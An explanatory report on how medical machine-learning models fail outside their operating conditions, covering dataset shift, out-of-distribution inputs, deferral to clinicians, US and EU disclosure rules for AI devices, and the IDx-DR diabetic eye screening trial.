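# Medical machine learning in use: stating operating conditions, detecting departures from them, and handing decisions back to people

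## What operating conditions are and how a model leaves them

Medical machine learning uses computer models that find patterns in the records, measurements or images of past patients and apply them to new ones. These models analyze X-rays and photographs of the eye, estimate the chance that a hospital patient has sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and sort patients by urgency. By March 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had listed 1,016 devices that use artificial intelligence, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how these systems deteriorate. A model tends to work well when patients, machines and routines are like those it was developed with, but these differ between hospitals and change over time.

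### From patient data to an action

A developer starts with examples, say several thousand chest X-rays, each labeled with whether the patient had pneumonia. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels as closely as possible. For a new patient, the software turns the X-ray into an array of numbers, and the model computes a score from it, usually between 0 and 1. The score affects the patient's care only once someone attaches an action to it, usually by setting a threshold. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of suggesting a biopsy once the estimated risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%.

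At a given threshold, a model's sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients but also causes more false alarms.

Two more measures describe the scores before anyone picks a threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which for yes-or-no outcomes equals the "c-statistic") is the probability that the model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0.8, for example, about 80% should turn out to have the condition. A model can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration. If a well-calibrated model's scores were all halved, the ranking would stay the same, but a patient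 whose true risk is 15% would score 7.5%, fall below the 10% threshold and get no biopsy.

### Why measured accuracy is local

All four numbers come from a particular set of patients, and Van Calster and colleagues argue that for this reason nobody can validate a model once and for all. Patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time.

Their example of a difference in patients is a study of models that diagnose ovarian cancer, covering 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. The models still performed fairly well at the other centres, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.93, modestly below the 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres.

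A model's performance can depend heavily on equipment. Researchers trained a model to find hip fractures on X-rays and measured an AUROC of 0.78. When they compared fracture patients only with others of similar age, sex, body mass, pain and history of falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner's model and manufacturer and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. Matching makes the task harder by design, so 0.52 doesn't measure how well the model would have performed in a clinic. But the drop suggests that much of the model's success came from signs of who the patient was, which scanner was used and how urgently a doctor had ordered the X-ray, and rather little came from the bone.

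Workflow leaves similar traces in the data. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues collect examples in their supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. In one analysis of hospital records, the time at which a doctor ordered a laboratory test was more useful to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of tests. A commercial melanoma detector's specificity differed by up to 40% depending on whether someone had drawn on the skin with a surgical marker. A model that predicted deaths in intensive care deteriorated suddenly when the data management software changed, because the new product recorded the same measurements slightly differently.

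The operating conditions of a model are the patients, equipment, data quality, setting and users for which its developer built and tested it. The intended use, called the "intended purpose" in EU law, is narrower and more formal. It is the developer's statement of what the device is for and which patients it may be used on. It might specify adults with a suspected fracture but not scanner models. Developers can record the remaining conditions in a model card, a short structured summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021), a survey, advises developers to describe the patients, devices and recording environment before they build anything. If the model then proves not to be reliable across that whole range, they may have to narrow the range to one patient group or a few types of sensor.

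### Three kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If X is the inputs (such as an image or blood results) and Y is the disease, the joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of input and disease occurs. Guan and colleagues classify shifts by which part of this distribution changes between training and use.

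**The inputs change.** In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X), the chance of disease given a particular input, stays the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes a hypothetical prostate model trained on research scans, mostly of younger men, from a high-resolution 3-tesla magnetic resonance scanner. Clinics then use it on older men scanned with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. The prostates differ in size and appearance, and the images are of lower quality. In pure covariate shift, the difficulty is that the model has seen few images like these. Real cases are seldom pure, since a weaker scanner may also lose information needed for the diagnosis. The paper classifies changes of scanner separately, as acquisition shift.

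**The disease becomes more or less common.** In label shift, P(Y) moves while ill patients go on looking like ill patients and healthy ones like healthy ones. Sensitivity and specificity can then hold perfectly steady while the meaning of an alarm changes. The number to watch is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

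Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and give it to 1,000 patients.

| | 10% of patients are ill | 1% of patients are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
| Ill patients flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy patients | 900 | 990 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 99 |
| PPV | 90 of 180 = 50% | 9 of 108 ≈ 8% |

Positive results from the same test go from being right half the time to one time in twelve. Prevalence commonly changes this much when a test moves from a specialist clinic to general screening. Even the smaller gap in the ovarian study matters. This imaginary test would have a PPV of about 76% at 26% prevalence and 50% at 10%.

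Calibration also suffers. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a sepsis model developed at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may predict risks that are too low at a hospital where 20% do. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that simple linear models are easy to correct for this, but adds that the underlying difference between hospitals is how common the causes of a disease are, and that a different mix of causes can also bring patients with different characteristics.

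**The relation between input and disease changes.** In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. Troponin, for example, is a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle. Finlayson and colleagues note that a positive result on older tests almost always meant a heart attack. Newer high-sensitivity tests are also positive in various other situations. A model that learned from old records to equate detectable troponin with a heart attack would now raise false alarms, even though its inputs look ordinary. This is probably the hardest of the three changes to notice, because comparing old inputs with new ones may not reveal it, and one has to find out what the patients actually had.

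Any of these shifts can appear on the first day at a new hospital. Drift is dataset shift that develops over time at a site where the model is already running. A well-documented example is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report that, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Its AUROC showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that tracked only how well the model ranked patients would have missed the problem. Patients had grown older, the mix of operations had changed and care had probably improved, so several kinds of shift occurred together. Drift can also be abrupt, as when a hospital upgrades its mammography software or COVID-19 patients fill the wards that a sepsis alert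 covers.

### Out-of-scope use and unfamiliar inputs

Dataset shift concerns whole groups of patients. Two further terms apply to the single case, and people often run them together.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input unlike the model's training data. The title of *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022) gives the standard example, in which a model trained only on chest X-rays receives a knee X-ray and still returns scores for lung disease. Out-of-scope use is use outside the stated operating conditions, whether or not the input looks unusual.

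A clear, good-quality X-ray can still be unsuitable for a model because of the patient's age. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise an enlarged heart using four collections of mostly adult chest X-rays, then tested them on X-rays of healthy children aged ten or under. A healthy child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so doctors apply a higher cut-off for children. The models did not, and they gave more false alarms the younger the child was. Adjusting the contrast of the children's images to match the adult ones did not help. All the children came from one hospital in Vietnam, so some of the false alarms may be due to the site, but that would not easily explain the trend with age.

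Out-of-scope use does not always produce a wrong answer. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies, some of which shared patients. All but two reported worse performance in children, and performance was worst in those aged two and under. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* reports results for one product on 2,273 children's chest X-rays. Overall, it had 67.2% sensitivity and 91.1% specificity. When the researchers excluded enlarged hearts and children aged two and under, these figures rose to 86.4% and 97.9%. The software may be quite good for a twelve-year-old with a suspected collapsed lung. That use is still out of scope if the software's operating conditions limit it to adults, because scope records what the developer has tested.

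An odd-looking input can also get a correct answer. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles and gave them to an image classifier. The classifier labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. There is no obvious brightness at which the pictures become "out of distribution". Familiar inputs can also get wrong answers, as about 6% of the originals did. These are not medical images, but the same distinctions apply in medicine. Whether a use is permitted, whether an input is familiar and whether the answer is right are separate questions, and a system that checks one has not checked the others.

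### The same idea in self-driving cars

Safety engineers who work on autonomous vehicles use a concept similar to operating conditions, called the operating domain or "operational design domain". The standard for driving automation defines it as the conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function", including weather, geography, time of day and type of road. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads traffic signs for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. The model may also never have learned a rare European sign that is inside the domain, because the training images contained too few examples of it.

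Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object to relying on such descriptions. People describe the domain in human terms such as fog, rain and road markings, while the model responds to arrays of numbers. Conditions that trouble a driver may not trouble the model, and the model can mistake a mural on a wall for a bus. They would rather probe the model to find out where it works, though they are unsure how feasible that is. The objection is reasonable in medicine too. "Adults with a suspected hip fracture" is a sensible description of where the hip model applies, but readers would not guess from it how much the make of the scanner matters. Still, a hospital can check a human description before it buys a model, and probing can add to that description without replacing it.

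### Stating, detecting, handing over

To keep a model within its operating conditions, the developer first has to state them in enough detail for a hospital to compare them with its own patients and machines.

Staff or software must then detect departures from the stated conditions. For some conditions, such as the patient's age or the scanner model, a program can read the file and stop before the model runs. Recognizing unfamiliar images requires a detector that compares each one with the training data, and drift shows up only when staff compare groups of patients over time. Guérin and colleagues point out that a detector that rejects unusual inputs will discard some correct answers and let through wrong answers on ordinary inputs. Detectors also cannot be relied on to enforce the stated scope. In *Trust Issues* (2020), researchers left whole groups of patients out of the training data and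 tested whether several methods would detect them in hospital records. The methods failed for every group except newborns, whose records differed most from the rest.

Last, a person has to take over. Deferral means that a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. When a model declines to predict because the input does not meet its conditions for use, its output is called "indeterminate". *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, says that a trustworthy model must be able to decline such cases and leave them to a human expert.

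Deferring a case to an expert works only if the expert then judges it independently, which may not happen. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Finlayson and colleagues cite older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Preliminary studies suggested that it helped radiologists, but some later analyses found that they did worse with it. A hospital that sets up deferral therefore also has to decide whether the expert should see the model's score.

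## What device developers must state in the United States and the European Union

The maker of an AI medical device gives the regulator a long file on how it built and tested the device, and the regulator keeps much of that file confidential. The user receives the labelling, which in the EU includes "instructions for use". A hospital that wants to compare a model's operating conditions with its own patients and machines has to work from the labelling and whatever part of the regulator's file becomes public.

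### Binding law, guidance and drafts

In the United States, the general labelling rules are binding, cover all medical devices and do not mention training data. The maker of a prescription device must supply directions that let a licensed practitioner use it safely and for its intended purposes. These include its indications (the conditions and patients it is for), hazards, contraindications and precautions. If the device is for the general public, a layperson must be able to follow the directions. For some types of device, the FDA has added binding "special controls", which can include extra labelling duties. A separate federal rule covers prediction software supplied with electronic health records.

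Most of what the FDA has written about labelling for AI devices as a whole is advice. *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), published jointly by the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA, lists ten principles. Under the ninth, users should have ready access to the intended use, the model's performance for appropriate subgroups, the characteristics of the training and test data, acceptable inputs, known limitations, and how the model fits into clinical work. This is close to a full statement of operating conditions, but it is only one sentence long and is not binding.

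*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance the FDA issued that January, has the most detailed American list of what developers should state. Even final FDA guidance is only a recommendation except where it cites a law, and every page of this draft is marked "Not for Implementation". It was still unfinished in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency made finishing it one of its top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. The FDA is taking comments on those priorities until 30 November.

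In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already requires makers to include a long list of items in the instructions for use. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if an outside certification body must assess it before sale, as it must for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk use.

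These extra duties are law, but they do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, delayed their start for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to limit the overlap between the AI Act and the device regulation. In December 2025, it also proposed amending the device regulation to move medical devices into a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree to this proposal. A company planning a product for 2028 therefore can't be sure which of the AI Act's disclosure duties it will face.

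Regulators also coordinate through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose members include the FDA and the European Commission. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (N93, 7 April 2026) includes a short list of labelling elements. It describes itself as neither regulation nor guidance, though individual countries may adopt parts of it.

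### Item by item

The table compares the main texts. "No general duty" means that the rules that apply to all devices do not require the item, although special controls may require it for a particular type of device.

| What the maker states | US labelling law (binding) | FDA's 2025 draft (not binding) | EU device regulation (binding) | EU AI Act (binding from 2 August 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
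| Intended use | Indications and purposes | How the AI serves the intended use | Intended purpose, indications, contraindications | Intended purpose and risks from foreseeable misuse |
| Patient population | Through indications and contraindications | Demographics of the development data | Target patient groups | Performance for specific groups, when appropriate |
| Training and test data | No general duty | Sources, sites, sample size, how experts set the correct answers | No explicit duty | Relevant information, when appropriate |
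| Inputs and equipment | As far as safe use requires | Compatible devices and settings | Compatible equipment, minimum hardware and network | Input specifications, when appropriate |
| Performance | No general duty to give accuracy figures | Metrics with confidence intervals, also by patient group, site and equipment | "Performance characteristics" | Accuracy level and metrics |
| Known limits | Hazards and precautions | All known limitations, including minor ones | Residual risks, warnings, limitations of use | Circumstances that may lower accuracy or cause harm |
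| The human's role | Directions for use | Degree of automation and how to use the output | Intended users and their training | Measures for human oversight |

**Intended use and patients.** Both the US and the EU place their firmest requirements on what makers state about intended use and patients. EU law takes the intended purpose from the label, the instructions, the clinical evaluation and the sales material, so a company cannot write a narrow purpose in the manual and advertise a broader one. The company must also name the patient groups. A maker of chest X-ray software that has evidence only for adults should therefore limit the software to adults. Article 13 of the AI Act also requires makers to describe risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and using that software on a two-year-old would probably count.

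**Training and test data.** Neither the general US rules nor the EU device regulation requires makers to tell users what data a model was trained on. The FDA recommends giving the sources, study sites, sample size and demographics of the development data, and the criteria or expertise used to determine the correct answers. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires makers to provide, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data "or any other relevant information" about the training, validation and test sets. A maker could therefore argue that it only has to describe acceptable images, not the patients whose data were used to develop the model.

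A submission to the FDA may give the regulator much more information. The draft calls for the names of the clinical sites, the dates of collection, the uncertainty in the correct answers, and an explanation of why the test data are a robust check. In general, the test data should come from different sites than the development data. The agency's reason is that a test will not expose a misleading pattern, such as the choice of scanner, if the pattern is present in both the training and the test data. This applies directly to the hip-fracture model described earlier.

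**Inputs and equipment.** EU makers must already identify the equipment that can safely be combined with their device and, for software, the minimum hardware and network. The FDA draft is more specific to models, covering a list of compatible devices or specifications, acceptable acquisition protocols, and the effect of losing an input. It also covers fields that share a name but differ in meaning. For example, a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a field called "sex", with one recording sex at birth and the other self-reported sex. The software will accept either, so the maker has to define the term in the installation instructions.

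**Performance.** The EU device regulation requires "performance characteristics" without defining which ones an AI maker should report. Article 15 of the AI Act will partly close this gap by requiring makers to declare levels of accuracy and the metrics they used. Article 13 adds the circumstances that may affect accuracy and, when appropriate, results for specific "persons or groups of persons". Because makes of scanner are not groups of persons, a maker would have to disclose a weakness on one make only as a circumstance that may affect accuracy, and only if the weakness was known or foreseeable.

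The FDA draft recommends reporting results by patient characteristics, geographic site and data collection equipment, all with confidence intervals. If a hospital can choose the threshold that triggers an alert, developers should report performance at each setting, again by subgroup, and explain how users can tell which setting is active. Otherwise a hospital may cite the sensitivity measured at one threshold while using another.

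**Known limits.** US and EU labelling law covers hazards serious enough for a warning. The FDA would also like makers to disclose less serious limitations, such as a training set with few patients who had a rare form of a disease. This is hardly a reason to forbid use, but a doctor would want to know it when the model suggests that diagnosis.

Under the EU device regulation, makers must state who the users are and what training they need. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires makers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The instructions must describe the measures that make this oversight possible.

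Under Article 26, the hospital, which the Act calls a "deployer", must follow the instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must also make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A hospital that feeds a model data from an unsuitable scanner would then breach a duty of its own. Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyze performance data throughout the product's life. IMDRF observes that manufacturers are legally responsible for monitoring but may in practice depend on hospitals for much of the data.

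The FDA, Health Canada and MHRA principles emphasize the "Human-AI team", rather than the model in isolation, where a person is involved. But a maker could meet most of the accuracy requirements above with figures for the model alone, so users may not learn how well doctors perform with the device.

### The FDA's invented heart test

The FDA draft ends with a sample public summary and a completed model card for an imaginary product. The software analyzes an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity) to screen for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. It returns one of three outputs: Disease X is present and needs further evaluation, Disease X is unlikely, or the recording failed the quality checks.

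A hospital would learn from the sample card that the software is for patients over 22, that it accepts 10-second recordings from four named ECG models at 500 readings a second, and that a negative result should not end the investigation of a high-risk patient. The developer trained the model on 30,000 patients from two hospital networks and tested it on 25,000 from five health systems. An ultrasound scan of the heart within 30 days of the ECG provided the correct answer. In the test, sensitivity was 84%, specificity 83% and PPV 55%. The card also describes a one-month trial at each new site before general use.

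It has weaknesses too, and since the FDA wrote it as a model for others, they are worth looking at.

The study excluded patients with pacemakers, but the indications for use, the official statement of whom the product is for, do not mention pacemakers. Someone who reads only that statement would conclude that a 70-year-old with a pacemaker is eligible. The exclusion appears further down, in the description of the study, so the user has to notice that the intended use is broader than the operating conditions.

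The positive predictive value (PPV) of 55% holds where 20% of patients have Disease X. The card lists that 20% prevalence with the training data but not with the test results, although it appears in the longer summary. The product's stated benefits include screening in places without heart imaging, where the disease may be much rarer. At a prevalence of 2%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be about 9%.

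Subgroup results are also in the summary but missing from the card. The summary reports a sensitivity of 83.6% for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who made up 0.3% of the test, or 75 people. If a fifth of them were ill, as in the whole study, that figure is based on about 15 patients, and its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 59% to 95%. The FDA left the subgroup intervals blank because the data are fictitious, and it tells makers of real devices to fill them in. But the card flags only people under 40 as insufficiently studied, though the test would have included about 2,500 of them.

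The summary concludes that the product performs better than an older device, with 87% sensitivity against 82%. The 87% comes from the developer's internal evaluation during model building. In the independent test, the product's sensitivity was 84%, with an interval of 82.9% to 85%, while the older device's interval was 78% to 85%. The difference is then two points instead of five, and because the intervals overlap, there may be no real difference.

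A model card can follow the recommended format and still mislead in these ways. A hospital would do better to read the full summary, starting with the exclusion criteria, and to recalculate the positive predictive value for its own patients.

### What the public can read

Real summaries usually contain far less than the invented one. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to 31 August 2024. For each device, they recorded whether the documents reported a clinical performance study and, if so, whether they included certain facts about it. They did not grade the quality of the evidence.

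| Public information | Devices |
|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 of 903 (55.9%) |
| Documents state that there was no such study | 218 of 903 (24.1%) |
| Unclear whether there was a study | 180 of 903 (19.9%) |
| Study design given | 246 of 505 (48.7%) |
| Information on sex subgroups | 145 of 505 (28.7%) |
| Information on age subgroups | 117 of 505 (23.2%) |
| Sensitivity reported | 183 of 505 (36.2%) |
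| Specificity reported | 176 of 505 (34.9%) |

A sensitivity figure was therefore available for about one in five devices on the whole list. The documents described a study as randomized for only 12 devices. A hospital would usually find no information on whether a product works in older patients.

The route to market is part of the explanation. Of the 903 devices, 877 went through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This does not always require a clinical study. The maker must usually publish a summary, but its purpose is to explain the basis for equivalence, not to tell hospitals where the model works. The maker may file a "510(k) statement" instead.

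The audit's figures measure how much a hospital, researcher or patient can learn from the FDA's website. They don't measure how well makers tested their devices, because a fact missing from the public documents may still be in the confidential file or the product's manual.

Windecker and colleagues also found that 43 of the devices had been recalled. By their counts, 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical study were recalled, compared with 7.8% of those explicitly reported to have none. The lack of a study may not explain this difference, because two-thirds of the recalled products included hardware, compared with about a quarter of the rest, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

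Reporting was also poor in earlier years. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* reports that *STAT*, a health news outlet, counted 161 AI products that the FDA had cleared between 2012 and 2020. Public documents gave the amount of validation data for 73 of them. The documents broke that data down by gender for 13 of the 73 and by race for seven. The share with information on sex seems to have risen since, from 18% to 29%, though the two counts used different definitions.

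A larger and more recent review gives its main result in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. It covers devices on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025. Patient outcomes are a stricter test than accuracy, because a model can detect a disease correctly without helping patients live longer or better. The researchers used automated searches of PubMed, a database of medical papers, to find outcome studies, and followed links on the FDA's summary pages to find registered trials. They could have missed trials that those pages did not link to, so three may be an undercount, but they would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion that few devices have been tested on patient outcomes.

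Outsiders have less public information to audit in Europe than in the United States. Windecker and colleagues note that there is no dedicated public list of AI devices with a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. The device regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most diagnostic software. Researchers have had to look for published papers instead. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites an older count in which van Leeuwen and colleagues found peer-reviewed performance information for 36 of 100 CE-marked AI products. If the AI Act's duties survive the current proposals, it will improve the information buyers receive from 2028. It will help outsiders compare products much less, because instructions for use go to the hospital.

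### The developers' case against fuller disclosure

Developers have reasons to publish little. Good medical data are expensive to acquire and label, and a list of sources shows competitors where to find them. Under the 510(k) route, a detailed performance table gives the next company precise figures to match. US law protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the FDA draft keeps that protection for public summaries.

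There is some evidence that commercial worries affect disclosure in practice. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* scored three medical AI tools on a survey about their purpose, data, ethics and deployment. Each answer received 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on whether it gave none, some or all of the requested information. Two tools scored 67% and one 59%. Business constraints and limited information about outside datasets were major obstacles. For example, a developer that trained on somebody else's images may be unable to disclose the patients' ages or ethnic backgrounds because it does not know them. Three tools are too few to generalize from.

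The trade-secret argument is convincing for source code, model weights and perhaps the names of data suppliers. The FDA's sample card, for example, identifies its training hospitals only as "Hospital A and Hospital B". The argument is much weaker for the facts that a hospital needs most. A competitor would learn very little about how to build the product from a statement such as "Tested on adults over 22, on these four ECG models, with this sensitivity and this interval".

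Cost is a more serious objection, at least for subgroup results. Suppose a regulator wanted to know the invented heart test's sensitivity for Pacific Islander patients to within about five percentage points. The developer would need some 200 ill patients from that group, which means testing roughly 1,000 of its members if 20% are ill. If the group makes up 0.3% of everyone tested, an ordinary sample would have to include more than 340,000 people. Developers can reduce this number by deliberately recruiting from particular groups, but no company can do so for every combination of age, ancestry and equipment.

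Makers can disclose a model's limits without testing more patients. A maker can state that it tested the model on 75 patients from a group and that this is too few for a reliable estimate. Adding this statement costs almost nothing, and the hospital can then run its own check before relying on the model for those patients. The maker already has much of the other information to be disclosed, because it needs it to develop the product and answer the regulator's questions.

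The last objection is that clinicians don't read labels, so longer labels will only hide the important warnings. Regulators partly agree. IMDRF warns that interpreting complex outputs without clear explanation can overburden users and hinder decisions, especially in emergencies. The FDA cautions that additional information may reduce understanding, and that badly designed explanations of a model's output can significantly mislead people.

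This is a good argument against handing a forty-page manual to a nurse in an emergency department, but it doesn't justify withholding the same information from the people who buy and install the system. They have weeks to read it and can ask for missing numbers. Clinicians need only the part relevant to their current patient, when they use the result. Both IMDRF and the FDA suggest putting such information on the screen.

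For some operating conditions, it would be safer not to depend on users reading about them. The FDA notes that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. The hypothetical heart test already rejects recordings that fail its quality checks. Its makers could have it also reject recordings from patients under 22 or from a fifth ECG model, and ask whether the patient has a pacemaker before it gives a result.

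## Diabetic eye screening without a doctor reading the image

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no noticeable symptoms in its early stages, when treatment works best, so doctors advise a yearly eye examination. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to that schedule, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). A family doctor's office could photograph the retina during an ordinary visit, but someone still has to read the photographs.

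IDx-DR is software that reads retinal images to screen for diabetic eye disease. The FDA authorized it in April 2018, making it the first AI system in any field of medicine allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician looking at the image. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed it LumineticsCore and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review. Like the FDA's hypothetical heart test, it rejects poor-quality images before giving a result.

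### What the FDA authorized

The FDA explained its decision in a public summary, DEN180001, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces in full. The software detects "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy, roughly the point at which a yearly check is no longer enough and the patient should see an eye specialist. It is for adults who have been diagnosed with diabetes but never with diabetic retinopathy. The label warns against using it to screen for diabetes itself or for other eye diseases such as glaucoma.

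Clinics may use it with only one camera, the Topcon NW400, and the maker needs new evidence to add another. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a separate study that the maker ran at eight US practices in 2023 for LumineticsGo, a handheld version that takes one photograph per eye with a different camera.

The trial behind the 2018 authorization had stricter entry rules than the official indications. It enrolled people aged 22 and over and excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who had had laser treatment, injections or surgery for the retina. The FDA notes that the labelling is for patients without visual symptoms, but the two-sentence indications do not mention symptoms. They therefore do not exclude a patient who complains of floaters, although the trial did. The pacemaker patients in the FDA's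 sample model card fall into the same gap.

Operators need no experience photographing eyes. Those in the trial had one four-hour training session and had to certify that they had successfully photographed ten people.

### One patient's visit

A 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, for example, is seeing her family doctor. A medical assistant confirms that she has diabetes, has never been diagnosed with retinopathy and has no vision problems. He takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and one on the macula (the area of sharpest vision), and uploads all four to the maker's server.

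A quality algorithm first checks whether the photographs show the right area of the retina and whether the focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. If they fail, the assistant learns within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and he tries again. Under the trial's protocol, he would have three attempts. If those failed, he would put drops in the patient's eyes to widen the pupils, wait up to half an hour and have three more.

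Once the photographs pass the quality check, the diagnostic algorithm looks for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines these findings into one result. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, staff should refer her to an eye specialist. If it does not, she should come back in 12 months. The only other output is "insufficient image quality", an indeterminate result. The FDA warns that a patient who gets no result even after the drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract, and staff must retest her immediately or refer her.

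Among trial participants who eventually got a result, 64.7% needed only one set of photographs and 23.6% needed the drops. For most of those who had drops, the first set taken afterwards was good enough.

The quality check covers only the photographs. According to a later FDA summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), the analysis requires no other information. The software therefore cannot confirm that a patient has diabetes, and a sharp photograph of a 15-year-old's retina could pass. Staff have to check age, diagnosis, symptoms and earlier treatment, and make sure a referral leads to an appointment. Neither FDA summary describes an automatic check of the camera, though that would be easy to add if the image file records the camera model.

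### The pivotal trial

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices across the United States enrolled 900 people. After the practice's operator had used IDx-DR, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures of each retina and scanned its thickness. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures without seeing the software's output. Abràmoff and colleagues had both a grade and a software result for 819 participants.

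The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy (a sensitivity of 87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (a specificity of 89.5%). The usually quoted figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model corrects for the researchers' deliberate recruitment of extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes. The software flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of retinopathy, so the 25 people it missed had less severe disease.

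This is good evidence by the standards of the field. The trial took place in ordinary practices with beginners operating the system, and an outside contractor locked the software and kept the company away from the results. But IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder. The paper also describes the software as exceeding a target of 85% sensitivity, but only the point estimate did, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%.

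An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Some of the drop probably comes from a harder comparison, because the laboratory experts graded the same photographs as the software, while the Wisconsin readers saw more than twice as much of the retina. Beginners also took worse photographs than professionals do.

The positive predictive value (PPV) was 73% among participants, about a quarter of whom had the disease. In a practice where 10% of patients have it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 48%.

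### Counting the patients who got no result

All these figures exclude people whose photographs never passed the quality check. This excluded 33 of the 852 participants with a usable grade from Wisconsin, so the software produced a result for the other 819 (96.1%).

The FDA's 2022 summary covers 850 participants, 31 of whom got no result from the original software. The counts imply that five of the 31 had more than mild retinopathy and 26 did not. These figures make it possible to include the 31 again when calculating the test's accuracy, which then depends on how one interprets "no result".

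| How to count patients with no result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 173 of 198 = 87.4% | 556 of 621 = 89.5% |
| Treat each as a wrong answer | 173 of 203 = 85.2% | 556 of 647 = 85.9% |
| Treat each as a referral | 178 of 203 = 87.7% | 556 of 647 = 85.9% |

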